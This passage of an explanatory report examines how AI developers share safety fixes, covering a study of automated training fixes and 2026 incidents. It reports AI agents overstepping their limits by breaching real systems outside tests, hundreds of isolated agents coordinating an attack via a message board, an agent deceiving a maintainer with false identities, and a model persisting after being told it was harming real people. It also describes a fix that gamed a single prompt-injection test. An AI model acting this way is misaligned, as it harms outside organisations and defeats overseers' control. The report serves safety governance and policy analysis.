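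Developers also have to check for side effects that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A rival that copied such a fix and ran only the usual tests would conclude that it had worked.

### Ten fixes on larger models

Chen and colleagues' study is the broadest test of whether training fixes carry over. For each of the ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one processor. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers then applied a leading method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

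They measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

One test of hallucination, for example, had a starting score of 0.577 out of 1, so closing 40 per cent of the gap to 1 would raise it to about 0.75. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that did not improve the score on every test scored zero for that failure.

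| Failure | Share of gap closed on the small model | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B (Alibaba) | Qwen 4B (Alibaba) |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B (Google) | Gemma 9B (Google) |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B (Alibaba) | Qwen 4B (Alibaba) |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B (Microsoft) | Olmo 7B (Ai2) |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B (Ai2) | Phi 14B (Microsoft) |
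| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B (Microsoft) | Phi 14B (Microsoft) |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B (Meta) | Phi 14B (Microsoft) |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B (Meta) | Llama 8B (Meta) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B (Ai2) | Phi 14B (Microsoft) |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 26% | Qwen 2B (Alibaba) | Qwen 4B (Alibaba) |

The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ai2 is an American research institute. The methods still helped on all ten larger models, as measured by a test the agents had never seen. The larger model came from a different developer in only four cases, but these are the closest the study comes to one company borrowing another's fix.

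The researchers carried over a method by running it again on the new model. This suits most of the methods the agents proposed, because 74 per cent of them drew their training examples from the model's own answers. A developer borrowing one would not need access to the original developer's model or data.

Borrowing a fix could save a lot of processor time. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure, or about 75 hours' worth at half an hour each. A developer that borrowed the fix would run only the most successful method, although a run takes longer on a larger model.

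Proving that the fix is safe still takes a lot of testing. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so a method could lower a score by ten points and still pass. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company with paying customers would want to know about a loss of that size, and would have to run its own, larger tests to detect it.

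All of these models are also tiny by frontier standards. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this had closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. This shows that the search can work on a frontier model, but both models came from Anthropic, and Sonnet 5 devised a new fix instead of borrowing one.

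The study includes a small test of sharing. When the researchers stopped the five agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the proportion of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing the survey of published research lowered it by nearly nine points. Each comparison rests on a single run, so chance could explain some of the difference.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more general worry that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and that developers may then believe they have solved a problem when they haven't. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests, which make such errors easier to catch, and they do not claim that their results extend to harder problems.

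### Shared tests and open tools

A developer can benefit from knowing how another company's model failed even when it has no use for that company's fix. This knowledge is most useful as a test that others can run. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such tests. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, and one AI model acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools. Another model then scores the conversation for deception, harmful compliance and similar behaviour. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models, including its competitors', on 111 such situations.

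Chen and colleagues used Petri as a final check on their methods, with scores from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one in the middle scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. If that pattern is general, a developer could borrow a mid-ranked method and lose little safety. The researchers saw the pattern in only two failures and leave open whether it is general.

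A shared test can mislead if developers train towards it. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single test of prompt injection to improve on, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. It closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second test and widened the gap on a third by 11.9 per cent, neither of which had been used to develop it. The method improved results on one test without removing the underlying hazard. An industry that pooled its knowledge of a failure would therefore need several tests for it, and would benefit from keeping some of them private, as MLCommons does.

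Anthropic has published the software that Chen and colleagues used to run their agents. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released a similar agent, described in *A3* (2026), that corrects safety failures with little human help. They report that it reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

Evidence that rivals use such tools on their own flagship models is harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a government body. None of the companies that tried gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, which included the chat platform Discord, was a competing frontier developer. Independent tests seem to spread more easily. xAI has published Grok's results on MASK, an honesty test that Chen and colleagues also used and that neither xAI nor Chen and colleagues' company created.

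Researchers at Anthropic could retrain models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba because those companies had put them online for anyone to download. They could not have retrained GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Outsiders can test how a closed model behaves, but only its owner can find out whether a rival's training fix would work on it.

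## What do AI developers tell each other today?

During 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on real computer systems they were not supposed to touch, in most cases during testing. These rival companies encountered the same hazard within months of one another, much as United and TWA did at Dulles. The leading developers already had a private agreement for exchanging safety information. Companies and governments have since proposed several more arrangements, most of which are still plans.

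### Tests that reached real systems

The best-known case began as an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Muncaster reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach. A separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages on such a board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

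On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, had the same problem in July. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of its 122 test runs (about 8 per cent), according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).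 The testers found no resulting harm. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8 per cent is not a failure rate for products on sale.

Two of Anthropic's cases involved web forms. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another model, practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

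*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds two cases in which a company was slow to tell others about an incident. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

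| Case | Happened | Noticed | Disclosed | Outside evaluator? | What others could have learned earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear | A test that staff believe is sealed may be open to the internet |
| Anthropic model files visa forms | May and August | By October | October | No | An agent may turn to the real site when the practice copy fails |
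| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July, by Hugging Face | No | Agents meant to be isolated may find a way to work together |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models act against real people and projects | July | By 4 August | 4 August | Yes: the UK institute tested both companies' models | An agent may deceive a real person to finish an exercise |
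| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October | No | An agent practising on live pages may submit real forms |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | By late August | By late August | To the government a month after discovery; to the public by late September | Unclear | Public bodies may be affected as well as technology companies |
| Google model hacks three companies | Unclear | Nearly two months before disclosure | When a newspaper asked | Yes: an outside lab | A developer also has to check the evaluator's isolation |

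If Anthropic had noticed its first breach in April and told its rivals, OpenAI would have had at least ten weeks to check its own test environment before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI companies usually could not warn others because they had not noticed the incident themselves. At Dulles, by contrast, the crew knew what had happened as soon as they looked at the chart, and the warning was held up later. Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false police tip and then told the police within a couple of weeks. The police complained about the delay, but a strict deadline for notifying them would have removed only the couple of weeks after detection.

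In the Medicare and Gemini cases, the failure came later in the chain, when the companies waited to share what they knew. OpenAI has apologised to Australia and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The authorities that ordered the A320 software change acted on preliminary findings, but they had an old software version to fall back on. A developer that reports early may have only a warning to offer, but that would still let another company search its own records, as apparently happened in July.

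Searching the records did not remove the hazard. Anthropic's model was still filing visa applications in August, after the company had disclosed its three breaches. In October, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. No private data was accessed, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Newspapers had covered the problem by then, but some of those testing agents evidently still needed a specific fix and someone to check it.

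Outside evaluators may be the easiest place to start sharing. If an evaluator's test environment has a gap, every client's models can escape through it, and one repair protects all of them. An evaluator that works for several rivals can also notice that their models fail in similar ways, as the British institute did. The institute published its account on 4 August, within about a month of the tests. Anthropic's own review of the case followed on 23 October and contained a detail that other developers would have wanted sooner. The model, Mythos 5, largely persisted even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people.

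Outsiders discovered at least one suspected case. On 28 September Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government that agents had tried to hack Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce thought they resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to them, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. If the agents were OpenAI's, their logs contained evidence of a near miss more than a month before the Hugging Face attack.

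The Associated Press notes that critics of the industry blame many of these events on security lapses at the companies. If they are right, fixes would be easier to share, because a failure to isolate a model can usually be repaired without retraining it, and a rival could copy the repair. A model's readiness to go on attacking is much harder to correct from a description.

### The Frontier Model Forum

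The one established channel between the leading developers is the agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum had spent a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may exchange:

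- vulnerabilities, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and tampering with training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or act autonomously.

Before signing the agreement, the Forum tried the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. It made sure researchers at other firms heard about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found, and about OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models.

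In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that members had exchanged information in the three agreed categories. Its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The mention of protocols suggests that members have shared some mitigations as well as hazards, although the categories do not include mitigations. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In November it published a draft scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, with comments due by 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

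Nobody outside the Forum can tell how many warnings companies exchange or what effect they have. The update does not give the number of warnings, how long they took to arrive, or any case in which a company changed a model because of one. It says that the exchange "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety, which is the same kind of evidence as hospitals' favourable opinions of their patient safety organisations. Confidentiality explains why the Forum does not publish the warnings themselves, but not why it leaves out the totals. NASA strictly protects its reporters and still publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it sends.

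The 2026 incidents also fit the categories poorly. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone attacking or tampering with a model. In July the models were the intruders, and the flaw was in how a company had set up its test. A member could report the event under "model autonomy", as a capability of concern, but recipients would then learn what the model could do and not which barrier had failed. A member that read the agreement narrowly might not send a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still listed the same three categories after the Forum published its paper on incident reporting in May 2026.

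Only Forum members may take part. The Forum plans to try sharing with others, starting with frontier developers that have not joined. It also wants to build channels to governments and make its system compatible with new arrangements for reporting incidents.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A broader proposal came from the cybersecurity industry. On 4 August 2026, a group of companies published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into advice. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. The contributors belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched eight days earlier. In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software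 projects shared by competing companies.

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, but wrongly describes it as a system for analysing accidents. SAFE would be more ambitious, taking in incidents as well as near misses, notifying the organisations affected, analysing what failed and publishing remedies. Notification would be "timely", but the announcement gives no number of days.

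SAFE's reviews would cover the model and everything around it, including safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, reviewers would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or software partner had undermined a control the company relied on. That question could have exposed the weakness in a test run by an outside lab. Companies might have to preserve the agents' prompts and actions, the versions of the model and its safeguards, records of who approved what, and a complete timeline. Another developer could use the version details to work out whether it had the same fault, as the owner of a packing robot could with the hazard record described earlier.

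The draft also suggests fixes for agents that reach real systems without permission. A company could block all outgoing connections by default, list the targets an agent may touch, have someone independent check the isolation, monitor actions as they happen, and stop the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. Safety engineers prefer protective devices like these to instructions, and none of them requires access to another company's model. SAFE could publish them as reusable tests, standard settings and machine-readable policies, so that developers could test their own systems instead of interpreting written advice.

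Members of the alliance have already released some tools of this kind. Microsoft's RAMPART turns incident findings into checks that engineers can repeat, and Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can reach, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. These tools are useful even if nobody sets up the exchange.

The proposal calls for independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Model developers, their business customers, researchers, infrastructure operators, cloud providers and government bodies could join. According to the published descriptions, organisations should be able to verify the recommended controls, but the descriptions include nothing like INPO's visiting teams, so a company would probably check its own work.

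SAFE was still a proposal in early September. Its main weakness is that the companies whose models caused the incidents may not take part. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Microsoft and Amazon, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But the Linux Foundation does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among the contributors to the draft. Hugging Face can report what an intruding agent did on its systems, but only the developer has the agent's full record. Without that record, reviewers would often have to guess why the agent left its test.

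### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. According to a brief summary by Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. A company tends to test for the failures it already worries about, so a rival with different worries can find ones it has overlooked.

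By September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this again, Mint reported, citing the technology news site The Information. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through the interface that paying customers use, and neither would keep the other's data. The data restriction presumably makes the deal easier to accept, since a developer could otherwise train its own model on a rival's answers. It may also make it harder to repeat a test later and confirm that a fault is gone, depending on which records the testers may keep.

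Such an agreement would not have caught most of the 2026 failures. A rival that queries a finished model through the customer interface learns how the model behaves, but it cannot see how the developer isolates its experiments. The agreement would also leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic's three breaches involved an internal model as well as two named ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has pledged to match it. Evaluators with that access could inspect the test environment, and one who worked at both companies would know if they had the same gap.

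OpenAI also publishes some smaller failures. Mint describes two that OpenAI presented as examples of reward hacking. One agent failed to retrieve some data and made them up, and another put files on the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. By the definition used in hazardous industries, the second is at least a near miss. Publishing it informs every developer, including those outside the Forum, but other companies would benefit more from a test that showed whether their own agents do the same.

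### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other large developers on a standards body. The body would be modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That regulator, FINRA, is a private organisation that writes rules for its member firms and can fine or expel them.

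Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan had not independently verified the report. These accounts describe a plan, although some of the coverage gives the impression that the authority already exists. The companies were still considering candidates for its chief executive.

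According to press coverage that Stan summarises, the authority would write rules on how developers test a model before release, how they report incidents, and how outside auditors qualify. The reporting laws define incidents differently, so a common standard for incident reports would fill a gap. The standard would not by itself ensure that members saw each other's reports, and the press coverage does not mention a shared hazard list or a procedure for distributing fixes.

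The comparison with FINRA is also weak because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses much of its business. The planned authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor, and its enforcement powers are not yet known. INPO is a closer precedent because nuclear operators also founded it themselves, but its criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little effect until the regulator shut the plant down.

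### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
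- an independent external auditor;
- a committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The monitoring must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording nearly describes the summer's incidents. However, all four layers operate within a single company. An auditor who finds a gap in the isolation of a company's tests reports it to that company's board, and the four promises do not oblige the board to warn anyone else.

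The Accord contributes to sharing through a separate sentence that commits the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". On 3 December government officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The White House then announced the following dates (CNA, 2026).

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
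| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The minimum standards are the item most likely to spread a fix between companies. The White House's wording, "minimum internal standards", would allow the companies to write them together or separately. If they write them together, they will have to compare what went wrong in their tests, and the developer with the weakest isolation will have to improve it. Separate standards may differ as much as the companies' present safeguards do.

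WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the signatories were already doing some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the station that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Still, the Accord's dates make it easier to judge than the Forum's agreement, since a company either has an external auditor on 31 December or does not. Meeting those dates would show that a company has put the promised measures in place, but not that agents have stopped reaching real systems.

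### Reports to governments and between them

In October the White House's new task force on AI also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models to the government, and it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the process. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

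The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker directed the agent, for instance through a prompt injection. Hoefer argues that the visa applications appear to fit this definition, although nobody had broken into anything. The agencies define near misses separately and offer companies channels for reporting both kinds of event. They also ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

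This gives the hazard a name, which the Forum's categories and the AI hazard lists did not. The reports go to agencies that could compare them and warn other developers. But an authority can receive a clear warning and fail to act effectively on it, as the FAA did after TWA wrote to it in 1970.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with endorsements from Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and others. Among other measures, it asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents across borders. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). These four include the home countries of most leading developers and the country whose institute reported on the July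 tests.

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). There, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for exchanging reports of serious failures and near misses. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that he compared it to the study of near misses in international aviation. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and the details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange the reports, and afterwards decide whether a wider system was workable.

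EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that the pilot's reports would come from governments, businesses and others that use AI, because most existing information comes from developers. A hospital in Singapore and a bank in Norway could report how the same model failed without waiting for its developer's government to join. But neither can change the model, so the pilot would still need a way to pass reports to the developer, and preferably to the developer's rivals. Finland and Norway promised further talks among experts, but they set no timetable and did not say they had accepted the pilot.

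## Do law and commercial secrecy stop AI developers from sharing?

The proposals for exchanging incident reports assume that rival developers may lawfully discuss their failures with one another. Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that some safety conversations would need special permission from the US government. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, but is a small obstacle to sharing a warning or a fix. Lawsuits over the incidents themselves are a more serious deterrent. Some fixes also contain details that a company would not want a competitor or an attacker to have.

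### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to an article about AI by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff need not show actual harm to the market. They judge most other cooperation under the *rule of reason*, weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

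An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and it might break antitrust law even if its motives were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

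Companies can share information about hazards and fixes and still decide for themselves what to build, when to release it and what to charge. If Anthropic tells Google how an agent got out of a test network, Google can close the same gap and compete as hard as before. In a joint statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of computer security threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, according to Mondaq. The statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and the measures against it, but not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans.

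Such a statement sets out how two agencies intend to use their powers. Customers and state governments can still sue, although judges may find the statement persuasive. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects fewer activities, but more firmly. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The partners may collect and exchange research information, so several developers could probably use the law to test fixes for prompt injection together. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, as an agreed slowdown would. Holland & Knight calls the protection only partial.

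The table applies these rules to four proposals that one developer might make to another after an agent has escaped from a test.

| Proposal | What each company can still decide alone | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|---|
| "This is how our agent got out, and this setting now stops it" | Everything | Close to the sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014 |
| "Let us test possible fixes together" | Everything outside the joint project | Rule of reason, with lower damages if the partners notify the agencies |
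| "Let us both require this setting in every test" | Most things, though the rule may burden some rivals more than others | Probably rule of reason; the outcome depends on why the rule is needed and who wrote it |
| "Let us both postpone our next models until spring" | Not the release date | Possibly illegal *per se* |

One arrangement can both share a technology and restrict its use. In 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had also agreed to delay installing the devices so that no company would have them before its rivals. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the allegation. An AI exchange could avoid this problem by leaving every member free to install a fix as soon as it has one.

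EU law similarly bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that promote technical progress, provided that consumers benefit, the restrictions are necessary and real competition remains. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

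### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. The first of his three steps, giving independent evaluators access inside each company, needs no agreement between rivals, but the second does. According to Holland & Knight, companies might agree to stop at certain levels of capability until a model had passed specific safety tests, or to limit the computing power they use in training. Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

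OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to talk about it. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Lehane was defending talks about safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted limits on development.

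The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep challengers out. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI.

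Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by contrast, reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so after Woodward spoke, or gone to other officials. Such an exemption would go further than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

Most specialists who have commented on the legal question seem closer to OpenAI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller also thinks developers have more room for joint work than the dispute suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance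 (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Several of these experts suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. The department issued one in 2000 for an electricity research institute's programme to exchange information about cyber threats. A letter would suit an exchange of AI hazards just as well, because the members could say in advance what they would share. A letter for a slowdown whose terms depended on what the next model could do would be much harder to write.

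*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns to legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles, which include audits and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own development. If Congress set the limit, companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement among themselves, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. None of the five headings is about companies sharing fixes with each other.

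### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours.

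The plaintiffs' reported claims are about the slowdown, not technical warnings or fixes. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs won, OpenAI could presumably still tell Google how its agents had reached Hugging Face.

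The case may still make developers more guarded. Plaintiffs often have to prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence, which can include regular private meetings between rivals. Mondaq advises companies to define any cooperation narrowly, limit the exchange of commercial information and keep making their own decisions. Sending reports through a trusted third party, which could remove release dates and business plans, would also help.

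The lawsuit is still at an early stage. On 27 October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company's case. That decision did not settle whether anyone had made an illegal agreement.

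### When a report becomes evidence

A cautious lawyer might advise AI developers against sending rivals warnings about hazards, or reading the ones they receive, because the warnings could be used against them in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose that an AI agent escapes and damages a hospital's computers, six months after its developer wrote to rivals about a similar escape. The hospital's lawyers would use the letter to show that the developer knew of the hazard. A rival that read the letter, did nothing and then had the same accident would also struggle to deny that it knew.

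Plaintiffs already use developers' public statements in this way. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups cite reported AI-assisted cyberattacks (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*) and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe (HeadTopics, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*). But silence would have protected the companies only to a limited extent, since Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

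Regulators can demand documents too. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure did not trigger it. Even so, a company may not want to describe its failures in detail to an agency that is investigating it, and the FTC is one of the two agencies that would issue any new guidance on sharing.

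The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. It covers defensive measures and *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical details of an attack or a security weakness. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* explains that companies may share both with the federal government and with one another. A company that shares this material as the Act prescribes cannot be held liable for sharing it, and rivals do not break antitrust law by exchanging it for security purposes. The Act does not allow them to exchange prices or plans for future competition. It also protects only the sharing, so a company whose agent broke into somebody's computers can still be liable for the break-in.

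The Act probably covers only some AI failures. A report of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face looks like a threat indicator, because it describes an attack on a computer system. A model that flatters users or invents data does not threaten any system's security, so the Act would probably not protect a report about it.

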